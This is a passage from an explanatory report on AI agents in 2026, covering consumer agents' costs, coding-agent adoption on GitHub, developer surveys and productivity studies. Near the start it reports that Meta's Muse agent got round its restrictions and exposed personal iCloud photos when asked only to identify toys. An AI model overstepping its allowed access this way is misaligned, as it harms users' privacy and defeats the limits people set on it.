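In return, users store more of their data with the company. The Xataka writer prefers to run agents on his own hardware for this reason, although he concedes that he gives up some of the privacy when he sends requests to a rented model.

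The safeguards did not work perfectly. In the week of Muse's launch, according to internal posts that Reuters saw, a Meta employee found that the agent had got round its restrictions and exposed personal iCloud photos. It had been asked only to identify toys in pictures from a child's party. Another employee asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes. A third found it so helpful in arranging a honeymoon that they called it the trip's "third participant". These reports can't establish a failure rate, but the ticket problem matters because the product's main attraction is that it keeps working unattended.

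Other companies can also limit what these agents do. Amazon blocked Muse from its shopping site soon after the launch, citing privacy and security.

### Running costs

OpenClaw is free, but its users pay for the model it runs on. At first, some used subscriptions they already had, but Anthropic later barred this use of Claude subscriptions. Running a model locally avoids token charges but requires a powerful computer, and hardware prices have risen.

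An always-on agent uses the model even when nobody is talking to it. An agent that checks an inbox every four hours does so 180 times in a 30-day month, and one that checks every half hour does so 1,440 times. At an assumed five cents a check, that would cost $9 or $72 a month before any other work. OpenClaw users who pay by the token see this cost on their bills and can tell the agent to check less often.

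Subscribers to the companies' agents have less reason to economise, because they mostly pay a fixed price. Meta charges $20 or $100 a month for heavier use of Muse. Dots come with OpenAI's Pro plans, which start at $100 a month, and with Business Premium at $20, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Anthropic doesn't charge Pro and Max subscribers extra for Duet.

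SpaceXAI soon had trouble with this arrangement. Elon Musk had said Grok Bot was growing faster than any product he had ever seen. On 1 November, after subscribers complained of reaching their weekly limits early, he said the cost of serving it had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". Teslarati's *Elon Musk's Grok Bot is picking up the phone now* (2026) reports that the company had reduced the limits.

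Two days later, Grok Bot users could have it phone US businesses. One user's agent spent 25 minutes on the phone with the internet provider Comcast and cut his bill from $84 to $45 a month, which saves $468 a year. Plans that include Grok Bot start at $30 a month, so the call saved him more than a year's subscription at that price. SpaceXAI received no extra payment for the call and had to pay for the computing.

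## How many projects and developers use coding agents

By April 2026, coding agents had left traces in about 26% of the established GitHub projects and about 72% of the new ones that one group of researchers examined. In a survey that summer, 90% of professional developers said they used agents at work at least once a week. These figures depend heavily on which projects or people the researchers included and what they counted as use, but not on how Anthropic or OpenAI define a user.

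### How researchers find agents on GitHub

Robbes and colleagues look for projects that use coding agents by searching for the files from which many agents read instructions. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, Cursor keeps its rules in a folder called .cursor, and Codex and dozens of other agents use AGENTS.md. Developers often save these files with the code so that everyone's agent follows the same rules. Others may leave them out of the shared code by listing them in a file called .gitignore. Robbes and colleagues search .gitignore for these names too, because a listing also shows that someone has set up an agent.

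They also search commits and pull requests. By default, Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author to each commit. Codex doesn't sign its commits but works on branches (separate lines of development) whose names begin with "codex/". GitHub's Copilot and an agent called Devin open pull requests from bot accounts. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them (*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 2026), so a search for bot accounts would miss their pull requests. Altogether, Robbes and colleagues have 196 search rules for 63 agents.

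The rules rarely match something unrelated to agents. The researchers dropped one file name, CONVENTIONS.md, because many projects use it for advice to human contributors. They then checked about 400 each of the matched files, commits and pull requests. Eight commits and one pull request were clearly false matches, and another 34 files and commits were borderline.

Counting agent instruction files can overstate use even when the files are identified correctly, because a file may be left over from a brief experiment. In February 2026, only 61% of the projects with signs of agent files also had a commit that the researchers could link to an agent. When a pull request carries an agent's mark, the researchers count all of the commits its author made in it as agent-assisted, although the author may have written some of them without an agent.

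The method probably undercounts agent use. Some users switch off the traces, and others let an agent write the code but make the commit themselves. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes instruction files that forbid the agent to sign anything. Researchers also can't search private projects, which hold about 82% of the code on GitHub, according to heise online's *GitHub*. Robbes and colleagues suspect that agents are more common in private projects because employers often pay for them.

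### Older and newer projects

For their main sample, Robbes and colleagues chose projects, excluding forks, that had at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code in August 2025 and some activity in the previous three months. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) applied the same size and popularity thresholds to projects created after 29 August 2025.

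| Projects | Date of search | Number of projects | Low estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older | Mid-October 2025 | Not reported | 15% | 19% |
| Older | 21 February 2026 | 128,018 | 22.2% | 28.7% |
| Older | Early April 2026 | 127,670 | 26.5% | 32.9% |
| New | Early April 2026 | 12,794 | 71.8% | 76.1% |

The paper on new projects gives 4 April 2025 as the download date for its list. This must be a misprint for 2026, because none of the projects existed in April 2025 and the paper's charts run to April 2026.

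The low estimate counts every project with any trace of an agent. In February, 15,467 of the older projects had agent files or mentioned them in .gitignore, and another 12,951 had only commits or pull requests marked as involving an agent. Together they make up 22.2% of the sample.

The high estimate includes an estimate of the projects that use agents but leave no trace. Since 61% of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits, the researchers assume that commits identify the same share of users among projects without such files. The 12,951 projects with agent commits but no agent files would then represent about 21,200, which raises the total to 28.7%. This assumes that every project with an agent file uses an agent. If some stopped using agents after a trial, commits identify more than 61% of actual users and the high estimate is too high.

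Both estimates count a project as an adopter if it has at least one marked commit since January 2025. They include projects that used an agent once and then stopped, so they show how many projects have tried agents but not how many still use them. Adoption among the older projects grew more slowly from September to December 2025 and then rose sharply at the start of 2026. This timing fits the evidence from Claude Code's revenue.

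New projects adopt agents more readily than old ones, but age doesn't explain the whole gap. About 29% of the youngest tenth of the older sample had signs of agent files in April, compared with 60% of the new projects. The sampling rules probably explain some of the rest. A new project had at most seven months to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines, which is easier with an agent, so the rules may have favoured projects that use agents, as Robbes and colleagues acknowledge. The 72% to 76% figure therefore applies to new projects that grew quickly and attracted some attention, and the share among all new projects could be much lower.

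Some very active individuals also raise the count. One developer accounted for 110 of the new projects with agent traces, more than Microsoft did. Many of the new projects were tools for AI agents, and the developers of such tools were likely to use agents already.

Agents also did more of the work in new projects. Among new projects with visible agent files, 41% had agents involved in over a fifth of their commits since adoption, compared with 21% of the older projects. The share among all new projects, for which the 41% is sometimes mistaken, is roughly a quarter. This estimate includes projects with marked commits but no files, and counts those without any trace of agents as non-users.

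The true share may be higher. The median commit that appeared to be purely human added 29 lines in the new projects and 10 in the older ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people had started writing so much more per commit, and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits without signing them.

### Why a typical project had so few agent pull requests

*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 25,264 pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code in 2,361 projects with at least 100 stars. The typical project had one or two of these pull requests in three months. In 42% of the projects, fewer than 5% of the contributors had taken part in any of them, even as reviewers.

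These results are compatible with those of Robbes and colleagues, who count a project as an adopter after a single trace of agent use. A project with one agent pull request in three months would be an adopter in their study and a light user in Raida's. All of Raida's projects had at least one agent pull request, so that study measures how intensively adopters used agents, not how many projects adopted them.

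The periods differ too. Raida's data cover May to July 2025, when Codex's cloud agent and the full release of Claude Code were only weeks or months old. Such data can become outdated quickly. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents had supported 18,375 of 114,134 merged pull requests (16%) in 391 Java projects, and that 40% of the agent-supported ones came in the last two months of the period studied.

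Counting only pull requests also leaves out most of Claude Code's work from that time. In the collection that Raida used, *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) counts 21,799 pull requests from Codex and 459 from Claude Code. Claude Code mostly made commits directly, and its normal workflow didn't include pull requests until the end of September 2025, so a project where it wrote half the code could have had no agent pull requests.

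A few projects used agents very heavily. Projects with one to five contributors averaged 50.2 agent pull requests in the three months, compared with 5.6 in medium-sized projects and 6.7 in large ones, although the median was low in all three groups. These averages imply a total of about 30,200 pull requests, but the study had 25,264, so at least one of the averages must be wrong. The imbalance is still clear from individual projects, since a few had several hundred agent pull requests with only one or a few people involved.

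In 79% of the pull requests, one person both reviewed the agent's work and added commits. A project with a single owner can therefore start using an agent without anyone else's agreement, while a large project may need its maintainers to agree on rules and find time for reviews. This may partly explain why small projects include the heaviest users, though Raida didn't test it.

### The share of commits and pull requests

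Counts across the whole of public GitHub give more weight to projects that use agents heavily. AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) reports the number of public commits in two weeks about six months apart:

| Week beginning | All public commits | Claude Code's commits | Claude Code's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 September 2025 | 27.7 million | 180,000 | 0.7% |
| 16 March 2026 | 57.8 million | 2.6 million | 4.5% |

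Claude Code's commits grew about 14-fold, but its share grew only about sevenfold because total commits also doubled. Commits without Claude Code's mark rose from 27.5 million to 55.2 million. Some of that increase may come from agents that leave no mark on their commits, in which case the 4.5% figure understates agents' share. Commits visibly marked as made with any AI coding tool were about 5% of the total in March.

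This series is hard to extend to the end of the year. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), a December report based on daily counts of agents' marks on GitHub, doesn't give agents' share of all commits. It reports 3.8 million Claude Code commits in the week of 23 November, while Amplifying's *Agent Trends* appears to show 11.5 million a week in late October. These would be about 7% and 20% of March's 57.8 million commits, though the total has probably grown since. Someone checking a forecast that the share would reach 20% could therefore get opposite answers from Amplifying's two figures, which are only a month apart.

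GitHub's own totals don't help much either. Claw Times (2026) quotes GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, as saying that it was handling 275 million commits a week, compared with 1 billion in all of 2025. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports that developers pushed nearly 100 million commits in August 2025, a record month. That is about 22 million a week, fewer than the public commits alone in AI Focus' count for late September. *Octoverse* and AI Focus must define commits differently, so dividing one's figure by the other's would give a meaningless share.

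At the end of November, Amplifying examined the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub and found an agent's mark on 17.8% of them, including Claude Code's on 16.9%. A separate count of all public pull requests created on 30 November found Claude Code's mark on 17.5%.

Earlier samples gave higher figures. Amplifying (2026) found marks on 21% of 600 pull requests in August, and chance could explain the difference between that and November's figure. The 32.5% that it reported for late September is too high for chance to explain. In October, agents had marked 30.1% of pull requests in 32 programming languages. Claude Code's weekly number of pull requests then rose by 19% in four weeks, so if the share marked by agents had really fallen from 30% to 18%, the total number of pull requests would have roughly doubled. A change in what the counts covered seems more likely. Amplifying also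 warns in its *Coding Agents Index* that some of its large estimates can change by 30% to 40% between runs.

A reasonable estimate of agents' share of public pull requests in autumn 2026 is therefore between a sixth and a third. Their share of commits may differ, because the tools save their work in different ways. Amplifying counts about 45 signed commits per pull request from Claude Code and about one per pull request from Jules, Google's coding agent.

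### What developers report

Surveys can cover private code and agents that leave no trace. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). It found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily.

| Tool | Earlier share using it at work | Share in May–July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
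| Claude Code | 18% (January 2026) | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% (a year earlier) | 21% |
| Codex | 3% (January 2026) | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% (January 2026) | 12% |

Claude Code's share was higher in the United States, at 47%. Of all the developers, 31% used Claude Code more than any other AI coding tool, which is about four in five of its users. Codex gained partly because more developers had heard of it. The share who knew of it rose from 27% in January to 65% by the summer.

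The sample is large enough that chance explains little of these changes. A bigger concern is that people interested in new tools may be more willing to complete a long survey about them. JetBrains weighted the results by region, employment, programming language and familiarity with its own products, but this may not fully correct for the problem. JetBrains also sells AI tools and offers several of the agents in its editors, so it benefits if agents seem normal. The January figures appear to come from a different JetBrains survey, which may account for a small part of the changes.

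The survey's 90% is much higher than any estimate for older GitHub projects, but it is a share of developers, not projects. If a developer uses Claude Code every day at work but not on the three old open-source projects they maintain, they count as a user in the survey, while all three projects count as non-adopters on GitHub. Someone who asks an agent one question a week also counts as a user in the survey. The 68% who use agents daily are better evidence that agents have become part of ordinary work, though this figure doesn't show how much of the code agents write.

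### How Copilot and Cursor lost ground

GitHub Copilot introduced many programmers to AI code completion and later gained an agent. It remains widespread in older projects, where Claude Code was only slightly more common in April 2026. Among new projects, Claude Code was about three times as common as Copilot. Many developers who took up Claude Code may have kept Copilot, since a third of the projects with identifiable tools in the February data used more than one.

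Amplifying has probably lost the signals it used to recognise pull requests from Copilot's agent and Jules. The weekly count for Copilot's agent fell from 12,966 in late October to 170 in Amplifying's December report, and the count for Jules fell from 27,021 to 9 over the same period. The report presents the Copilot drop as real, but two agents from different companies are very unlikely to have lost nearly all their users in the same month. The longer decline in Copilot's agent, from about 43,000 pull requests a week in early May, is more credible. Even that decline is weak evidence about Copilot's business, because Copilot has 4.7 million paying users, according to Amplifying, and much of their work is in private company projects.

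Cursor's share in the JetBrains survey fell most in China, from 28% to 16%. It is still a large business, with run-rate revenue of about $4 billion according to Amplifying. Public data don't measure its use well, because most people work with Cursor inside its editor and it signed almost no commits before February 2026.

SpaceX, which owns the maker of Grok, has since bought Cursor. OpenAI said on 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor had preferred GPT-5.2 for its browser experiment, so losing OpenAI's newer models could make the product less attractive. The announcement can't explain the fall in Cursor's share, because the survey ended before it.

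There is no clear sign of a sudden loss in November either. Pull requests by Cursor's background agents fell by 16%, from 128,000 in late October to 107,000 in the week of 23 November, which included the US Thanksgiving holiday. Codex's fell by 14% over the same period. Cursor's customers may also have switched to other companies' models without leaving Cursor.

### Firms at large

Agents are far more common among software developers than AI of any kind is among businesses. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports US Census figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Claude Code's use among developers grew much faster, from 18% to 39% in about half a year.

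The gap between the two figures exaggerates the difference in enthusiasm, because the Census counts firms and JetBrains counts people. Most US firms are small, and many employ no programmers. If every software company used agents and no one else did, the share of firms using them would still be low. But the Census figure covers AI in general, so the share of firms that use agents must be lower than 22%.

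McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. These include agents for work other than programming, and a company can be scaling them up in one department while most of its staff have never used one. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

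## Whether developers with agents produce more software

McKinsey's flat profit figures cover whole companies, so they don't measure whether their developers get more done. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Researchers who studied newer tools have mostly found gains, from a few per cent to more than a doubling. The range is wide partly because the researchers measured different things.

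### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment METR ran with 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

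The developers defined each task before the coin flip because AI can change the things that researchers count. An agent may write longer code for the same feature, or a developer may split one job into several pull requests, and both would look like extra output. Becker and colleagues measured the change in the time taken to finish a task:

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{AI}}]}{\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{no AI}}]} - 1$$

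*T* is the time a developer spent on a task, including any changes after review. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. *S* was 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages of *T* differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. The 19% estimate is adjusted for this difference in difficulty using the developers' own predictions of how long each task would take.

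The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones (their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times), but they misjudged the effect of AI. In a note on how it communicates its results, METR (2025) called this misjudgement a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

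Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

### Objections to the trial

The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This only partly answers the common objection that the developers were new to the tools, because 50 hours is little more than a week of full-time work and some skills may take months to develop.

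METR warned that the result might not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code. AI slowed the developers down more on the tasks they knew best, and they said it lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. The tasks were also short, because METR had asked developers to split up any that would take more than two hours.

AI may have led developers to do more than the task required. They wrote 47% more lines per predicted hour of work when they could use AI. But developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

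The study had only 16 developers and its interval starts at 2%, so the slowdown could have been very small. The result is reasonable evidence that these tools didn't deliver the large time savings people expected on this kind of work, but it is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. Even in 2025, METR had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution in these projects, though they typically left out tests or documentation.

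### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, many from smaller or newer projects. It used the same coin flip on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
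| Second trial, 10 from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

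As a hypothetical example, suppose AI saves 60% of the time on a quarter of a developer's tasks and 5% on the rest, and that all the tasks take equally long without AI. The average saving is about 19%, but if the developer submits only the tasks on which AI saves little, the experiment will find a saving of 5%. This bias is why METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis of the data, supports this. According to an automated summary posted with it, AI cut the time by an estimated 12% on tasks where developers expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on other tasks. AI therefore seems to help most on tasks like the ones people held back.

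METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more might refuse to take part. In May 2026, METR (2026) tried a survey instead, asking separately how much faster people worked with AI and how much more value they produced. It called surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence because people struggle to answer such questions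 accurately, as the first trial had shown.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

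That increase includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the part linked to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month. In simplified notation, their preferred model is

$$\log y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta A_{it} + \gamma \log(1 + C_{i,t-1}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *y* is the number of pull requests by developer *i* in month *t*. α accounts for lasting differences between developers, δ for anything that affected all of them in a given month, and ε is the unexplained remainder. *A* is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 otherwise, and *C* is the number of lines AI had written for them up to the previous month.

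Starting to use AI added 0.11 to the logarithm of the number of pull requests, an increase of about 12%. Accumulated use had added about another 0.27 by April 2026. The total of 0.38 means developers produced about 1.46 times as many pull requests, which is He and colleagues' main estimate.

The part that comes from accumulated use is less certain, because productive developers also accumulate AI-written lines faster. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

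The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests developers weren't just splitting their work into more pull requests to meet the target. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests for new features roughly doubled per developer, so the increase wasn't just routine maintenance. These figures don't measure how useful the extra code was, and AI may have made the pull requests longer by writing wordier code.

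He and colleagues regard their estimates as the high end of what other companies could expect, because the company they studied was unusually well suited to AI. It was young and enthusiastic about AI, didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects the estimated increase was 12%, and the true effect could have been zero. A bank with 20-year-old code should therefore expect much less. But the study ended in April 2026, so its estimates aren't an upper limit for later models.

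The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. That is still small compared with an engineer's salary, but the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

### What happened to review

The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, partly because it had more developers. The number of reviewers rose by only 50%, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The company coped mainly by automating reviews.

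| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| With written comments from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

These shares understate the change because they apply to a much larger total. If that total grew 3.1-fold, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, an increase far smaller than the growth in the total.

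AI-written pull requests that people reviewed took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author. The company's target counted only merged pull requests, so it didn't capture this delay.

### Code quality and maintenance

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. He and colleagues nonetheless describe the merge rate as roughly flat. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

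This is fairly good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but much weaker evidence about maintenance, because code can work for months before anyone finds it hard to change. Pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6-fold per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests on the same estimate. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether those bugs were in old code or in new code written by AI.

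The other studies that He and colleagues review disagree. Some link AI tools to more complex code, more rewriting and more technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. One also found that the extra output left a small group of experienced reviewers with more maintenance work. But *Echoes of AI*, a controlled experiment, found that code written with AI was no harder for other developers to extend later. Controlled experiments better isolate the effect of AI, but data from real projects may make slow damage to a large project easier to see.

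In METR's merge study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' solutions that passed the tests. The company's much higher merge rate doesn't contradict this, because its developers could correct an agent's code before and during review, and its reviewers may have been less strict. Agents' code needs checking, but there isn't yet good evidence on how much work it takes to maintain over several years.

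### From commits to releases and downloads

The company's data stop at the pull request, but users benefit only when a change reaches them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the process beyond that point for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They combined public activity with Microsoft's records of who used its coding tools. They compared each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI without it showing in the data.

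The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds the unrounded figures.

| Measure | Code completion | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working on their own | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
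| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The paper's summary rounds the increase in commits to 180%, a sum that combines people who adopted code completion in 2022 with people who adopted agents in 2025. Demirer and colleagues didn't observe any one group whose commits rose that much. The figure also averages each person's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, although their combined commits rose by 11%. This matters because agents working alongside developers raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

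People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. These developers' commits were still 23% higher after several months, so busy periods could explain some of the effect of agents, but not most.

The 30% figure for releases could understate the change in finished work. A project that releases a new version every month may put twice as many improvements into each one without changing its number of releases. Demirer and colleagues also had to leave out developers with no recent releases, who were the majority. Even so, each release would have to contain far more than before to close the gap with commits.

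App stores give some evidence about whether people use the additional software. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions also increased, and new Android apps recovered modestly after years of decline. But the total use of each month's new releases in their first three months didn't rise in any of the three stores, as measured by ratings for iPhone apps and downloads for Chrome extensions and Android apps. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

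Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly fail to find users. That seems right on average, but some probably found a small audience. The share of iPhone apps with at least ten ratings fell by a third, while the number of new apps at least doubled, so the number that reached ten ratings probably rose. People also have limited time for apps, so better ones could replace older ones without raising total use. App stores also don't include software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

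### A worked example of the bottleneck

An article from MIT Sloan about the study describes reports that developers can now do in minutes what used to take a whole day. Even if that is true of writing code, the rest of the work limits the overall gain. Suppose a feature takes ten hours, of which four go on coding and six on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing it. The 40% share for coding is only an illustration, not a measured value. If coding becomes five times faster and nothing else changes, the feature takes 0.8 + 6 = 6.8 hours, so the whole job is about 1.5 times faster. The general formula is

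$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

where *p* is the share of the work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets. With *p* at 0.4, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.67 times faster.

The gain shrinks if faster coding makes the other steps slower. If reviewing the agent's code adds an hour, the feature takes 7.8 hours and the speed-up falls to about 1.3. If the team instead automates half of the other six hours of work, the feature takes 3.8 hours and the speed-up is 2.6. The company that He and colleagues studied automated much of its review, which may be one reason its output rose so much.

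Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible formula for how a gain at one stage carries over to the next:

$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

*A* is the factor by which output grows at one stage, and *G* is the resulting factor at the next. θ sets how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one's output, and σ measures how easily more of that output can substitute for human effort. The best fit to the code completion data is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3.

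Code completion multiplied lines of code by 3.28. For that increase, the formula predicts about 54% more files, compared with the 51% that Demirer and colleagues measured. Even with unlimited lines of code, files would rise by only 59%, because the human effort at the next stage stays the same.

Demirer and colleagues chose the model's values to fit these data, so the close match isn't an independent test of the model. The results for agents are more informative. Agents working alongside developers increased the number of files, commits and pull requests by much more than the formula predicts from lines of code alone. The researchers think this is because agents also help with the later stages. If so, the bottleneck isn't permanent, and the gap between commits and releases should narrow as agents take over more of the process.

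### Why the estimates differ

**The choice of measure** explains the largest differences between estimates. Within one study of the same agents, lines of code rose by 741% and releases by 20%. Percentage changes in time and output also can't be compared directly. Finishing each task in 18% less time means completing 22% more tasks per hour, so METR's estimate for its returning developers is closer to the company's 46% than it first appears.

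Newer tools probably explain much of the change between METR's two trials. Among the ten developers who took part in both, the estimated effect of AI moved from a slowdown towards a speed-up after agents such as Claude Code came into wide use. But the trials also differed in date and in the tasks developers chose, so we can't isolate the effect of the newer tools.

The type of project also matters. METR's first trial used old, large projects, and the company's gains were smallest in its older projects. Differences between developers are harder to interpret. In the GitHub data, the least active developers gained the most in percentage terms, but they started from very little. At the company, He and colleagues found no significant differences between junior and senior engineers.

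Average gains are much lower when they include people who rarely use AI. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US but has raised developers' output of code by only 3.6%. The study counts all AI-written code, whether or not an agent wrote it, so the 3.6% figure doesn't measure the effect of agents.

Researchers also disagree about why the gains grow over time. He et al. link the growth to developers' accumulated use, but they couldn't separate the effect of use from that of better models, because an invented model release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer et al. attribute more of the growth to better models. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect declined and levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.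 If better models explain most of the growth, new adopters should get most of the benefit at once, but if practice matters more, they may have to wait months for it.

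## Forecasts of 2025 and 2026 checked against events

Several groups made forecasts, with dates and numbers, of what AI would do in 2025 and 2026, and most of those dates have passed. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the forecasts for 2025 that the website AI Digest began collecting in late 2024. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would soon write 90% of code. A month later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. In February 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted Claude Code's share of commits on GitHub.

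| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Digest survey, winter 2024–25 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | 60% on OSWorld at the end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey | $16 billion combined run rate for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Amodei, 10 March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | About 50% at Anthropic after seven months, over 80% after fourteen |
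| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* | Computer-use agents "struggle to get widespread usage" in mid-2025 | Correct |
| *AI 2027* | $18 billion run rate for the leading company in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027* | $55 billion run rate for the leading company in 2026 | About $80 billion in October (outside estimate) |
| SemiAnalysis, 5 February 2026 | Claude Code at "20%+ of all daily commits by the end of 2026" | Probably below 20% in late November |

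### Scores and revenue at the end of 2025

AI Digest recruited its survey's 421 respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

Respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems. On Cybench, which uses tasks from cybersecurity competitions, they expected a best score of 62%, but it was 82%. Some respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous.

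The size of the forecasting error on OSWorld depends on which result counts. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3%, then changed it to 72.6%, which Simular's system got with ten attempts at each task. Forecasters who assumed one attempt per task were therefore closer than the table suggests.

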